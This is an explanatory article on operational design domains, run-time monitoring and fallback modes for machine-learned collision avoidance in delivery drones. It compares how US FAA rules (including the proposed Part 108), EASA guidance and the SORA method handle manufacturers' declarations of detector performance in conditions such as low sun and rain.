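# Operating limits and fallback modes for machine-learned collision avoidance in unmanned aircraft

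## How drones avoid collisions, and what an operating domain is

Detect and avoid (DAA) is the set of functions an unmanned aircraft uses to sense other traffic, judge the risk of collision and manoeuvre away. United States rules require pilots to see and avoid other aircraft and to give way to those with the right of way. *Estimating See and Be Seen Performance with an Airborne Visual Acquisition Model* (Underhill, Maki and colleagues, 2023) describes DAA as an electronic means of meeting those duties. Some DAA systems use machine learning, either to find the other aircraft or to choose the manoeuvre. Engineers can vouch for a learned component only in conditions like those they trained and tested it in, so they need a written statement of those conditions, usually called an operational design domain (ODD).

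Amazon's MK30 delivery drone, for example, carries parcels of up to five pounds beyond the remote pilot's visual line of sight (BVLOS). The US Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA's) *Finding of No Significant Impact and Record of Decision* for a proposed Detroit service sets out the permissions for these flights. According to Amazon, the drone relies on its cameras in flight to determine whether to evade another aircraft, and its perception software includes machine-learning algorithms trained to recognise aircraft. Suppose one of these drones is cruising late on a winter afternoon, just after a shower. The sun is low ahead, there is water on the lens, and a light aircraft that doesn't broadcast its position is approaching from the direction of the sun.

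A drone has little time to avoid such traffic. In *DAA for an Autonomous Delivery Drone*, Callari, Kamon and colleagues (2026), engineers at Amazon Prime Air, put the range for reliably detecting it at less than a kilometre. At a closing speed of 50 metres per second, that leaves less than 20 seconds. If glare halves the detection range, less than ten seconds remain, and the avoiding manoeuvre takes several of those to reach its full extent.

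Amazon tested the MK30 for light rain by submerging spinning motors and spraying the aircraft with water. These tests address whether the aircraft keeps flying, not how far away its cameras can detect other aircraft. *Securing your Airspace* (2021) warns that cameras may fail to detect small targets reliably in fog, cloud or rain, and *A Task-Driven Evaluation of UAV Detection and Tracking under Synthetic Fog* (2026) describes severe drops in performance for detectors trained mainly on clear images. *Developing Modular Autonomous Capabilities for sUAS Operations* (2022) reports that one detector's performance changed with the lighting and that it had not been trained for low light. All three works concern cameras used to detect drones, which are smaller than light aircraft, so they indicate the direction of the effect but not its size for the MK30.

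Human pilots lose range in poor visibility too. Underhill and colleagues build on a model in which a pilot's rate of spotting an aircraft is

λ = β · (A / r²) · exp(−2.996 r / R)

where β is the effectiveness of the pilot's search, A the visible area of the other aircraft, r its distance and R the visual range in the prevailing air. For an aircraft one kilometre away, a fall in visibility from ten miles to one cuts the rate to roughly a fifth. The model rests on flight tests with human observers in daylight. A camera with a neural network behind it needs its own curve, and that curve may have drops in places where a pilot's has none.

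### From first detection to return

Callari and colleagues simulated the whole chain with the MK30's tracking and control software. Ten times a second, a model of the onboard detector either outputs an estimated position for the intruder or misses it, with a probability that depends on distance. The tracking software combines successive estimates into a track with a position and a velocity. It then extrapolates the intruder's path at that velocity to predict the closest point of approach (CPA), the moment when the two aircraft will be nearest. If both aircraft hold their velocities, with relative position **r** and relative velocity **w**, the time left until the CPA is −(**r**·**w**)/(**w**·**w**). An aircraft 800 metres ahead and 20 metres to one side, closing at 50 metres per second on a parallel path, will pass in 16 seconds at a distance of 20 metres.

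The software next classifies the track as a threat or not. If it is a threat, the drone commits to a single pre-programmed manoeuvre. It moves sideways, up or down to the edge of a tube around its planned route, 30 metres in radius in these tests, and flies along the edge without changing its forward speed. Twenty seconds after starting the manoeuvre, it begins a gradual return to its route. Staying within the tube keeps the drone away from ground obstacles and other drones' routes. Katz, Moss and colleagues (2025) point out in *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* that the pilot handles the return on a crewed aircraft. An unmanned aircraft may need an automatic method that does not create a new conflict on the way back.

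Which way a drone should steer to avoid an intruder depends on its sensor. A camera measures the intruder's bearing well but its distance poorly, while a Doppler radar usually measures distance well but bearing poorly. So with a camera, the intruder's plausible positions at closest approach spread out along a plane that contains both aircraft's velocities. Callari and colleagues found that steering at right angles to that plane worked much better than steering directly away from the intruder's predicted position.

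### Traffic that broadcasts and traffic that does not

Drones can most easily detect aircraft that transmit signals. Such cooperative traffic carries a transponder, which answers radio interrogations, or ADS-B equipment, which regularly broadcasts the aircraft's satellite-derived position. Amazon says its operations team monitors these broadcasts and keeps its drones away from airports, so the drone's own ability to detect and avoid aircraft may be the last line of defence. Non-cooperative traffic does not transmit these signals, so the drone must find it with cameras, radar, infrared or sound. Katz and colleagues give gliders and ultralights as examples of aircraft that may lack transponders.

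Low sun can make a camera miss an aircraft, but it does not affect radio broadcasts. The conditions in which a camera is reliable therefore matter most for detecting non-cooperative aircraft, which do not broadcast their position, because there may be no other source to correct a miss.

### Perception and decision logic

Machine learning can be used at two points in the chain. In perception, a network detects aircraft in images, radar returns or sound. In decision logic, a network selects the advisory (the manoeuvre to fly) from the estimated positions and motion of both aircraft. Amazon says the MK30 uses machine learning for perception, while the decision rules that Callari and colleagues tested for it require only a few vector products.

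Kapoor, Higgins and colleagues (2025), in *Demonstrating ViSafe*, split the work in a similar way. Their networks detect an intruder in video from two cameras and estimate its distance, and a conventional controller changes the drone's planned path when the two aircraft risk coming too close. The team flew the system against real intruders at closing speeds of up to 144 kilometres per hour. The controller has a mathematical safety guarantee, but it is active only while the vision module supplies a track, so the guarantee does not cover undetected aircraft.

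Learned decision logic was mostly developed to save memory. The ACAS X family of avoidance systems stores a score for each possible manoeuvre in a very large lookup table, and researchers have trained neural networks to reproduce the table in less space. Katz and colleagues list seven inputs for horizontal manoeuvres: range, bearing, relative heading, the two aircraft's speeds, the previous advisory and the time until vertical separation is lost. An engineer can set minimum and maximum values for inputs like these. A frame from a ViSafe camera has about 1.25 million pixels, and limits set pixel by pixel would not be useful, so the engineer has to describe a vision network's limits indirectly, through conditions such as brightness, blur and weather, and may leave out something that matters. A decision network can also choose badly when its inputs are well within its limits, if the perception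 system gives it the wrong range to the other aircraft.

### Well clear, near mid-air collision and risk ratio

Well clear is the separation that an aircraft must keep from others in normal flight. A near mid-air collision (NMAC) is a pass within a much smaller fixed distance. Testers count NMACs in place of collisions because this lets them simulate aircraft as points. Katz and colleagues cite an estimate that fewer than one NMAC in ten is an actual collision.

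The well-clear distance varies with the drone and the traffic. *Demonstrating an Equivalent Level of Safety for sUAS in Shielded Environments* (Edmonds, 2021) gives the well-clear volume for small drones near crewed aircraft. *Intent-Aware MPC for Aircraft Detect-and-Avoid with Response Delay* (2025) gives the general definition for cooperative aircraft en route, and NASA's *Evaluation of Non-Cooperative DWC with Open-Loop and Closed Loop Simulations* (2019) compares candidate definitions for non-cooperative aircraft.

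| Boundary | Horizontal | Vertical |
|---|---|---|
| Well clear, cooperative traffic en route | 4,000 ft projected miss, with about 35 s or less to go | 450 ft |
| Well clear, non-cooperative traffic (one NASA candidate) | 2,200 ft | 450 ft |
| Well clear, small drone from crewed aircraft | 2,000 ft | 250 ft |
| NMAC | 500 ft | 100 ft |
| Collision with an aeroplane or helicopter, as Callari and colleagues score it | 23 ft (7 m) | 11.5 ft (3.5 m) |

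The small-drone distances came from millions of simulated crossings. The conclusions on collision risk had not yet been validated when the pilots' association AOPA reported the distances in 2017. ASSURE's *Validate sUAS Well Clear Requirements*, an FAA-sponsored project, started from the premise that nobody had yet assessed such thresholds as a whole against right-of-way rules, sensor limits and the behaviour of other pilots. One participant, Unifly (2026), announced in January 2026 that it had completed its part. A report for the FAA uses a separate term, "small well clear", for encounters between two drones, and describes the term as not yet adopted.

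The NMAC distances are older and rest on weaker data. *Remote ID for separation provision and multi-agent navigation* (2023) traces them to pilots' estimates of distance in about 4,500 near misses in 1968, and questions their use for aircraft with a wingspan of a metre or less. Katz and colleagues note that smaller volumes have been proposed.

By these figures, the MK30's manoeuvre is a last resort. A 30-metre sidestep cannot restore a separation of 2,000 feet (610 metres). The manoeuvre does not always take the drone out of the NMAC volume either, since a drone that climbs 30 metres out of a dead-centre conflict is still about two feet short of the 100-foot limit. This is a good reason to score such a system on a volume closer to the size of real aircraft, though its results then cannot be compared directly with those of systems scored on NMACs.

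The risk ratio is the probability of an NMAC with the avoidance system divided by the probability without it. A value of 1 means the system makes no difference. The 2020 edition of ASTM F3442, an industry standard for smaller drones, sets a target of 0.30 for encounters with crewed aircraft that lack ADS-B. Underhill and colleagues examined whether the standard's targets match the safety that pilots achieve by eye. Callari and colleagues used the same ratio with their smaller collision volume. Of 10,000 simulated encounters, 980 ended in a collision when the drone did nothing. The number fell to 81 (a risk ratio of 0.083) when the drone steered directly away from the intruder's predicted position, and to 34 (0.035) when it steered away from the plane. Nine of those 34 collisions would not have happened if the drone had held its course.

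The better figure somewhat overstates the system's performance, because hot-air balloons account for 566 of the 980 baseline collisions and the drone avoided all but one of those. Against fixed-wing aircraft, the intruder in the winter-afternoon case, the ratio was 0.10. When the team gave the drone less room by halving the tube's vertical extent, the overall ratio for the better policy rose from 0.035 to 0.127, and the simpler policy outperformed it. The simulated detector has the detection rates and position errors of the real onboard system, so the results apply in low sun or with a wet lens only if those rates and errors still hold.

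### Operating domains

Aviation has long used written limits of this kind, such as the flight envelope, which sets out the combinations of altitude and speed at which an aircraft must work properly. The term "operational design domain" came from the makers of self-driving road vehicles, according to *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues, 2023). The paper divides a domain into environmental parameters such as weather and brightness, operational parameters such as altitude, and the health of the system.

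An FAA *Certificate of Waiver* issued to Amazon in February 2026 contains all three kinds of limit, although it covers flights within sight of the pilot and trained observers, not BVLOS deliveries. It forbids flight at night, in twilight, in cloud or in visibility below one statute mile, limits height to 230 feet and requires any installed avoidance sensors to be working. It sets no explicit limit on rain or the angle of the sun, so a flight into the glare half an hour before sunset could comply with it.

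Kaakai and colleagues call this kind of data a "novelty", meaning that it lies inside the domain as defined but would have fallen outside if the definition had included one more parameter.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) uses the term "operational design domain" (ODD) differently from the car industry, as Werner, Christensen and colleagues (2026) explain in *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation*. In road vehicles, the ODD describes the operating conditions of the whole system. EASA calls that the "operational domain" (OD) and keeps "ODD" for the learned component, which it calls the AI/ML constituent. The two need separate names: "system ODD" for the conditions in which the whole collision-avoidance system has approval to operate, and "model ODD" for the data-level conditions for which engineers designed the learned component.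 EASA describes its *guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, the source of these terms, as a first set of objectives and not yet definitive guidance.

The model ODD is more detailed than the system's, since developers use it to choose training data and to check that the data cover the conditions of use. It is also often narrower. In an example from Kaakai and colleagues, a learned component for take-off has to work from 1,300 feet below sea level to 15,000 feet above it, but there are too few recorded take-offs below sea level to train on. The designers therefore restrict the model to altitudes of zero and up, and something other than the model must handle take-offs below sea level. Designers sometimes make a model's domain wider than the system's to gain robustness.

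A fallback mode is the predefined behaviour that replaces machine-learned avoidance when it is no longer trusted. To start it at the right time, the aircraft needs a run-time monitor, which checks in flight whether the system is still inside its ODD or behaving acceptably, and a transition criterion, the measurable condition that triggers the switch. Amazon describes a similar arrangement on the MK30, in which a separate computer monitors the primary flight-control algorithm and, if it detects an anomaly, switches to a backup controller and starts a return to home. But the sun can dazzle a camera without disturbing the flight controls, so a monitor that tracks only flight control may not detect the problem. Even if the drone does turn for home, it could still collide with a light aircraft on the way because its cameras remain dazzled.

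The designers and regulators of such a drone must therefore settle what conditions the manufacturer declares, what the aircraft does outside them, and what measurable event makes it switch to that behavior and back.

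## What regulators require manufacturers to declare

A regulator can get a drone's operating conditions in writing when it certifies the design, when the manufacturer declares that the design meets a standard, or when an operator asks permission to fly. The United States certifies a few drone designs and approves many operations one at a time. The FAA now proposes to rely on manufacturers' declarations for most low-altitude BVLOS flights. Europe mainly approves operations, and is separately drafting rules for machine learning in aviation that directly address the model ODD but do not yet bind manufacturers.

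### Certifying a design or approving an operation

To get a type certificate, a manufacturer gives the FAA evidence that its design meets airworthiness criteria. The FAA checks the evidence and writes the resulting limits into the certificate and the flight manual. If the manufacturer departs from the approved design, the FAA can suspend or revoke the certificate.

The FAA (2022) published criteria of this kind for the Wingcopter 198, a delivery drone. They start from a concept of operations, in which the manufacturer describes the intended flights, including the weather, the airspace and any collision-avoidance equipment it wants approved. The draft criteria based the durability and reliability tests on population density, but after public comments the FAA based them on the operating environment limits set out in the concept of operations, so the manufacturer's description now shapes what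 it has to test.

The criteria handle bad weather much as an ODD would. The drone must stay under control in whatever rain, snow or ice the manufacturer lists. If the manufacturer leaves one of these out, it must prohibit flight into known weather of that kind, and either prevent accidental entry or give the drone a way to detect the weather and leave it. Wingcopter did not ask for approval to fly in known icing.

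This comes close to a declared limit with a monitor and a fallback mode. But success under the criteria means that the drone keeps flying under control, and they require a test of detect and avoid only if the manufacturer requests approval of that function. Without such a request, a drone that flies well in a shower but cannot detect another aircraft through the rain could still pass.

Type certification is also slow. The FAA proposed the Wingcopter criteria in November 2020 and issued the final version in March 2022, so the company waited 16 months to learn exactly what it had to show. The agency was still writing criteria for one design at a time two years later, when its *Airworthiness Criteria* (2024) set them for the Hummingbird, a drone from the delivery company Wing.

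Operators can also ask the FAA to approve a particular operation. DroneXL (2025), a drone news site, lists the available routes, including the air-carrier rules for deliveries and a statutory exemption for drones above 55 pounds. The operator describes its flights, and the FAA sets conditions and can withdraw permission if the operator breaks them. Amazon's February 2026 waiver, which sets cloud and visibility limits, is one such approval.

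Experts cited in Autonomy Global's *The Delta Between Approved BVLOS Operations and FAA NPRM* credit such approvals with hundreds of thousands of safe flights over densely populated areas. The operator holds the approval, but the manufacturer has the data on what a learned detector misses. Amazon has both because it designs its own drones. A company that buys its drones may know only what the supplier chooses to disclose.

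### The proposed Part 108

On 7 August 2025 the FAA and the Transportation Security Administration proposed a new Part 108 of the federal aviation regulations, which would replace most of this case-by-case system for BVLOS flights below 400 feet. *The BVLOS Rulemaking* (Nilsson, 2025) puts the proposal at more than 700 pages. A summary by the law firm DLA Piper, *FAA proposes comprehensive UAS BVLOS regulatory framework* (2025), gives the maximum take-off weight as 1,320 pounds and the maximum speed as 87 knots.

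Operators would need either a permit or a certificate. A permit for package delivery would allow up to 100 active drones of up to 55 pounds each, over areas up to Category 3 on a five-step scale of population density. An operator exceeding any of those limits would need a certificate, which would require a formal safety management system and closer FAA oversight.

Under the FAA's proposal, the manufacturer would no longer need a type certificate. It would instead send the FAA a declaration of compliance, stating that its product meets industry consensus standards the agency has accepted. According to the FAA's fact sheet, manufacturers would develop and test their aircraft to meet these standards and would also develop their aircraft's operational limitations.

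Those limitations are the natural place to state a system ODD. How fully they describe a camera's performance will depend heavily on the standards. If an accepted standard sets a maximum risk ratio but does not specify the light in which to measure it, a manufacturer could test on clear days with the sun overhead and truthfully declare compliance. Nobody could tell from that declaration how likely the drone is to spot a light aircraft against a low sun.

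Under US law, manufacturers of some small drones that fly over people declare that the aircraft stays within limits on the injury it could cause, and that they have shown this by a method the FAA accepts. According to the eCFR, the official online text of federal regulations, the FAA may rescind the declaration if the aircraft no longer complies, if the declaration breaks the rule against false statements, or in a safety emergency. When a safety issue remains unresolved, the agency issues a notice of proposed rescission with its reasons, and the declaration's holder has 30 days to respond.

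Part 108 would extend the declaration from physical properties to statistical claims, which are much harder for an outsider to verify. An inspector can check an injury limit by measuring the energy that one drone transfers on impact. To check how often a detector misses aircraft in low sun, the inspector needs either many encounters in low sun or the manufacturer's recordings of them.

### Which aircraft the drone would have to detect

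The proposal would also affect how often a manufacturer needs a learned detector. FAA's *Normalizing Unmanned Aircraft Systems Beyond Visual Line of Sight Operations* (2026), a request for further comments, summarises the relevant sections. A drone would have to give way to any crewed aircraft that broadcasts its position through ADS-B or an approved alternative (an "electronic conspicuity device"). Otherwise the drone would have the right of way, except in Class B and C airspace (the controlled airspace around busier airports), in areas in the highest population category, or when the crewed aircraft is taking off or landing at an airport or heliport.

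Drones would have to be able to detect and avoid non-cooperative aircraft only in Class B and C airspace and over Category 5 areas. This leaves a gap at small airfields. A drone outside Class B and C airspace would have to give way to a glider landing at a rural strip even if the glider broadcast nothing, but it would not need equipment able to detect the glider.

If the delivery drone flying towards the sun on a winter afternoon is over a suburb outside Class B and C airspace, and the approaching light aircraft is neither landing nor taking off, the light aircraft would have to give way. The drone would not need to be able to detect it. A manufacturer might still fit cameras, as Amazon does, but these sections would give it no reason to declare how far away the cameras can detect aircraft in glare.

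The FAA justifies the narrower duty by arguing that low-flying crewed aircraft are most concentrated in Class B and C airspace, so the risk of collision is highest there. It acknowledges that most aircraft in that airspace must already broadcast their position, but says some might not, for example because of equipment failure. AOPA (2025) welcomed the requirement but asked the FAA to apply it in all airspace. Outside Class B and C, aircraft generally don't have to broadcast, and there is more crop-spraying, seaplane and ultralight flying. AOPA has the better case on this point, since the ability to detect aircraft that aren't broadcasting is most useful where such aircraft are common. However, the FAA's argument is about collision rates, and AOPA's letter doesn't provide any.

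AOPA also doubts that pilots could give way in practice. It cites a 2017 Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University analysis of crewed aircraft flying at 60 to 160 knots near airports. The modelled probability that a pilot would spot a small drone was far below 50% in every case, and well under 10% for drones of the size hobbyists use. If those figures carry over to delivery drones, which are larger, neither aircraft in the winter-afternoon case could be relied on to detect the other.

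The proposal would relax the duties further in "shielded areas", within 50 feet of structures, on the assumption that few crewed aircraft fly there. The helicopter association VAI disputes this. Its *Part 108* reports that a small sample of its members flew more than 25,000 hours a year within 50 feet of structures, on work such as utility inspection.

Drone companies disagree about how widely detect and avoid should be required. According to Autonomy Global's *Rulemaking Watch*, Amazon told the FAA that every Part 108 drone needs it, partly because it also helps with birds and kites. Wing opposed a general requirement to detect non-cooperative traffic, arguing that the safety benefit doesn't justify the added weight and complexity in every use. Both companies have a commercial interest in the outcome. Amazon, for example, has already built such a system.

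The FAA received about 3,100 comments on the proposal, and more than half discussed right of way. On 28 January 2026 it reopened the comment period for 14 days. The notice mentions detect and avoid as a topic of substantial interest, but all seven of its questions concern how crewed aircraft can make themselves electronically detectable. The agency said it would disregard comments unrelated to those questions, which would include any proposal that manufacturers declare the conditions in which their detectors work.

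The FAA sent the final rule to the White House's Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs on 10 July 2026. Its substance was not yet public, according to *Part 108 final rule sent to OIRA for review* (Harrison, 2026). *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026) reported that the rule was still under review on 3 December and that a Government Accountability Office report had found gaps in the FAA's planning for collision avoidance between crewed and unmanned aircraft. The statutory deadline of 7 December passed without a rule, as *FAA Misses Congressional Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026) reported the next day. The final text may differ from the proposal.

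### European rules for learned components

EASA asks more than the FAA about the learned component itself. In its guidance for Level 1 and 2 machine learning, EASA asks applicants to describe the operational domain, including limits and assumptions, define the parameters of the model ODD, and trace them to that domain. Applicants also have to show that their data cover the model ODD. In service, the system should monitor whether its inputs stay within the range and the statistical distribution for which its performance holds, and should alert the user when they do not. Monitoring the distribution matters for glare because every pixel in a picture taken towards the sun can have a permitted value while the picture as a whole looks unlike anything in the training data.

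Applicants use the guidance, which is not law, to agree with EASA on how to show that a design is safe. In November 2025 EASA took a step towards formal rules by proposing detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, and acceptable ways of meeting them, in Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07. It planned a second proposal for 2026 to connect these specifications to the rules for particular areas of aviation. Drone manufacturers are not required to follow the specifications until a binding rule refers to them.

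The EU AI Act gives this work a legal basis by amending the EU's basic aviation safety regulation. Most of the Act does not apply directly to aviation products, including unmanned aircraft, but the amendment requires the European Commission to take the Act's requirements for high-risk AI into account when it writes aviation rules on AI safety components. Those requirements cover risk management, data quality, record-keeping, human oversight, accuracy and robustness. A drone manufacturer would therefore meet them mainly through aviation rules and deal with aviation authorities.

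The European specifications may not cover a drone that avoids traffic by itself. The guidance and the NPA cover Levels 1 and 2 of EASA's classification, which sorts AI systems by how they divide authority with a person. A Level 1 system assists a person who makes the decisions. A Level 2 system works with a person as a team, and at the upper end of that level it decides and acts while the person supervises and can override it. At Level 3, the person steps in only after an alert or has no part in the decision.

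A network that marks a possible aircraft on a remote pilot's screen belongs at Level 1. If the same network triggers an automatic manoeuvre, the classification depends on what the pilot can actually do. Under the US proposal, a supervisor's formal role can differ greatly from their practical one. Pilot Institute, a training company, quotes the FAA as describing the operations supervisor as the "final authority" for the safe operation of all the operator's drones, but DroneXL reports that the agency expects mostly autonomous flights with little or no involvement from the supervisor.

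With up to 100 drones in the air and less than 20 seconds between detection and closest approach, a supervisor would have to notice the encounter, understand it and override the drone before a manoeuvre lasting several seconds had taken effect. Level 3 describes that arrangement better than Level 2. Level 1 assumes that the information goes to a person, which weakens any argument by a manufacturer that its network belongs there because it only supplies information.

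As written, the specifications probably do not cover fully automatic avoidance. Much of their content would still be useful, because automatic avoidance also needs a model ODD, representative data and input monitoring. They lack requirements for what happens after an alert. A warning that the camera's images have left the model ODD helps only if someone has time to respond. Otherwise, the drone needs an automatic fallback mode, and rules for Level 3 would have to specify the evidence needed to support it.

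Regulators also need an industry standard with more detailed methods. EUROCAE and SAE International, which write technical standards for aviation, are jointly drafting ED-324/ARP6983, a standard for developing and approving products that contain machine learning. Its publication date has slipped repeatedly. The delay affects any system of declarations, including the American one, because a manufacturer can only declare compliance with a standard that exists. Until this one is published, a manufacturer could meet a general standard for detect and avoid and use its own methods to choose training data and test the network.

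### Approval of flights in Europe and the United Kingdom

European operators usually apply to a national aviation authority for permission to fly drones above the lowest risk category, under Regulation (EU) 2019/947. Most use the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA), a method from an international group of regulators. The operator estimates how likely its drone is to meet crewed aircraft. That estimate determines how well the drone must avoid them in flight, on a scale of no requirement, low, medium and high.

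At the low level, the operator should be able to detect about half of the aircraft in the relevant volume of air, and may use services that track aircraft broadcasting their position. At the medium level, it should be able to detect about nine in ten. The operator only has to declare that its system is adequate for the low level, but for the medium level it must supply evidence, and for the high level a competent third party must verify that evidence. The authority can limit, suspend or revoke the authorisation if the operator does not comply with it.

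An average of this kind can hide a dangerous condition. Suppose that in a tenth of a drone's encounters, the other aircraft approaches from the direction of the sun. A detector that misses all of these aircraft and finds all the rest would still have a detection rate of 90%. An authority that wants to know how well a detector works in glare therefore has to ask for its detection rate in those conditions.

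Under SORA, checks on the aircraft's design also become stricter as the risk of the operation rises. At lower risk, the authority can accept a declaration about the design. At higher risk, EASA verifies the design, and for the riskiest operations it requires a type certificate. Europe thus uses declarations where mistakes should do the least harm, while Part 108 would use them for all the aircraft it covers, up to 1,320 pounds.

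The United Kingdom kept the EU's drone regulation when it left the Union and has since amended it. Its Civil Aviation Authority (CAA) adopted a national version of SORA in 2025. Operators apply to the CAA, and manufacturers can ask an approved outside assessor to examine an aircraft's technical evidence, so several operators can rely on one assessment. The UK has no equivalent of the EU AI Act, and the CAA has so far dealt with AI mainly through strategy and guidance. Outside assessment could work well for learned detectors because assessors can inspect confidential test data that a manufacturer would not show its customers, but they would need machine-learning expertise to judge it.

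### The case for and against declarations

| | Type certification | Manufacturer's declaration | Approval of each operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who makes the statement | Manufacturer | Manufacturer | Operator |
| Who receives it | Aviation authority | Aviation authority | Aviation authority |
| Form | Concept of operations and test evidence | Statement that the design meets accepted standards | Description of the flights, often with a risk assessment |
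| Who checks before flight | Authority | Mainly the manufacturer; the authority accepts the statement | Authority, sometimes with a third party |
| After a breach | Authority can suspend or revoke the certificate | Authority can rescind its acceptance | Authority can limit or withdraw permission |
| Main weakness for a learned detector | Slow to follow changes in software | Authority may never see the test data | Operator may not have the test data |

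Supporters of declarations mostly cite speed and scale. *Unlocking Routine BVLOS Operations*, by the drone industry's trade association AUVSI, says that the current patchwork of waivers and exemptions has limited scalability and slowed innovation. AUVSI expects consensus standards to bring products to market faster and free FAA staff for oversight. One declaration can also serve every operator that uses the design, whereas operation-by-operation approval requires the FAA to consider the same aircraft repeatedly.

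Software updates strengthen this argument. A manufacturer that finds its detector missing aircraft in low sun should be able to retrain it and install the new version quickly. If each new version needs months of certification work, the fleet will keep flying with the old one during that time. A declaration could shorten the delay, but the manufacturer would still need to repeat the relevant tests, because retraining can improve a network in one condition and make it worse in another.

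In comments on an earlier FAA proposal, the Commercial Drone Alliance (CDA) recommended light-sport aircraft as a model for Part 108. Manufacturers of these small crewed aeroplanes declare that their designs meet consensus standards, and do not need a type certificate. However, in a review completed in 2010, the FAA found that many of the light-sport manufacturers it assessed could not fully substantiate their statements of compliance.

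That finding supports the main objection, that the company with the most to gain from a favourable result both runs the test and judges it. The manufacturer of a learned detector also chooses the test data, and can affect the result without being dishonest. Its engineers may record mostly in good weather because test flights are easier to arrange then. They may also test so many versions of a network on the same recordings that they end up choosing one that happens to suit those recordings.

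The FAA would not have to take the manufacturer's word, because manufacturers would have to keep their compliance and test records, and the agency could inspect them and act on false statements. Inspection helps against fraud and poor record-keeping, but it works less well for a condition that nobody thought to test. For example, records can show that a detector found 95% of aircraft in the recordings, but an inspector would have to ask how many recordings were made with a wet lens to learn that none were.

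The Wingcopter criteria show that type certification alone would not solve this problem. It matters who examines the evidence, but also whether anyone has to produce evidence on detection in each condition.

One remedy is for the regulator or an independent laboratory to hold test data that the manufacturer never sees, so that its engineers cannot tune the network to them. This is difficult for cameras because a network trained on pictures from one camera may perform differently on pictures from another, so a shared library of recordings could be unfair to some designs and too easy for others. The laboratory could instead fly a real aircraft towards the drone under chosen conditions, such as a low sun, and count the detections. These flights would give strong evidence about the complete system but cover far fewer encounters, so the regulator would have to reserve them for the conditions that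 cause most concern and rely on simulation for the rest.

Manufacturers also need a reason to test difficult conditions. The experts cited in Autonomy Global's comparison complained that the proposal does not consistently give operators more freedom in return for stronger evidence about the aircraft. If a company that proves its detector works in low sun gets the same permission as one that never tried, testing only adds expense. A regulator could change this by treating any condition without evidence as outside the ODD. Only the company that had done the test could then fly late on a winter afternoon.

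In Flying's *Pilots Express Concerns With Part 108 Drone Proposal*, drone companies call some of the proposed design rules too prescriptive, while pilots' groups call the duties to detect and avoid insufficient. At the FAA's listening sessions in January 2026, some participants asked for performance requirements that did not tie them to a particular technology. Regulators can meet that request with an ODD declaration in which every manufacturer must state how well its system detects aircraft in low sun, but can choose whether to use cameras, radar or microphones.

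### What a usable declaration would contain

A useful declaration would let an operator decide whether to launch, let the drone's software detect when to stop relying on the learned component, and let an inspector test both. In the table below, "required" means that the item is mandatory in at least some drone approvals under a rule or certification basis already in force. EASA's guidance, its Notice of Proposed Amendment and the US Part 108 proposal count as proposals.

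| Item in the declaration | Status | Where it stands |
|---|---|---|
| Exact aircraft, sensors and software, including the version of the network | Partly required | Existing declarations and certificates identify the aircraft; EASA's material adds control of the learned component |
| System ODD: weather, light, height, airspace and state of the equipment | Partly required | US type certification asks for weather and airspace; Part 108 proposes operational limitations; sun angle and water on the lens are not standard items |
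| Model ODD, traced to the system ODD | Proposed | EASA |
| Types of traffic the system can detect, including non-cooperative aircraft | Partly required | SORA sets detection levels; Part 108 proposes a duty for non-cooperative traffic in some areas |
| Detection range and missed detections in each condition, such as low sun | Not required | SORA uses an overall fraction of aircraft |
| Amount and source of test data for each condition, and their separation from training data | Proposed | EASA |
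| What the run-time monitor measures, how often it misses a problem and how often it causes an unnecessary switch | Partly proposed | EASA asks for monitoring of inputs; error rates in these terms are not a standard item |
| Transition criterion for leaving machine-learned avoidance and for returning to it | Not required | ASTM's standard for run-time assurance offers a possible basis |
| Fallback mode for each way in which avoidance can stop being trustworthy | Partly required | US type certification requires a planned response to a lost link, but not to a dazzled camera |
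| Access for the regulator to test records and to the aircraft | Partly required | US declarations for flight over people; Part 108 proposes record-keeping |
| Events that oblige the manufacturer to repeat tests or amend the declaration, including retraining and reported near misses | Partly required | Existing approvals control design changes; none sets a specific trigger for retraining a detector |

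The FAA could obtain many of the missing items without another rulemaking if the final Part 108 keeps the proposed system of accepted standards. The agency could then refuse to accept any detect-and-avoid standard that lets a manufacturer report a single average across all light and weather conditions.

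## Writing down the operating conditions

A manufacturer's engineers have to write a system ODD and a model ODD before the manufacturer can declare them. Researchers at the German Aerospace Center (DLR) have tried this in two ways for the same collision-avoidance software. Werner and colleagues start from a description of the system's purpose, while Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, start from recorded data. Neither team measured how often the software prevents a collision, so a regulator can use their work to judge whether engineers can describe a system's limits, and where the description fails, but not whether the system is safe within those limits. The teams share four members, so they do not check each other independently.

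The software, PYCASX, is a research version of the ACAS X family that runs with a flight simulator. It contains two sets of neural networks. VCAS chooses vertical advisories such as "climb", and HCAS chooses turns. *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (2026) also uses VCAS and HCAS as its case study, partly because their ODD has clear bounds. They are therefore a favourable test for any method of writing an ODD, because a few numerical inputs are much easier to bound than a camera image.

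### From a description of flights to a table

Werner's master's thesis, *Ensuring the Trustworthy Development of AI-Based Applications Compatible to Future EASA Regulations* (2025), set out an earlier version of the method. This version begins with a concept of operations, which covers the existing system, the reasons for changing it, the new system's functions, the division of work between system and people, and a set of scenarios. Some scenarios must take place outside the conditions the system is designed for, to show readers the fallback measures.

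In the PYCASX concept, the system advises pilots in European Class C airspace as a last resort. Every aircraft broadcasts its position by ADS-B, and the two aircraft in an encounter do not coordinate their manoeuvres. The pilots check that an advisory is safe before following it.

The engineers next turn the concept into a system ODD. Werner and colleagues adapted the table format of ISO 34503:2023, an international standard for describing the ODDs of automated road vehicles. Each row gives an attribute, its value and unit, and a qualifier ("include" or "exclude"). The rows fall under three headings: scenery (fixed features such as airspace and terrain), environment (weather, and radio and satellite links) and dynamic elements (the aircraft). To find the attributes, the team divided the airspace into six layers, adapting a model of urban road traffic, and then consulted the relevant aviation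 standards. If the engineers find a new condition during this work, they have to check that the concept of operations still agrees with the table.

The PYCASX concept places the system in European airspace, but the table includes every latitude and longitude on Earth. This mismatch is probably harmless because the geometry of an encounter is the same everywhere, but a similar mismatch in a weather row could matter a lot.

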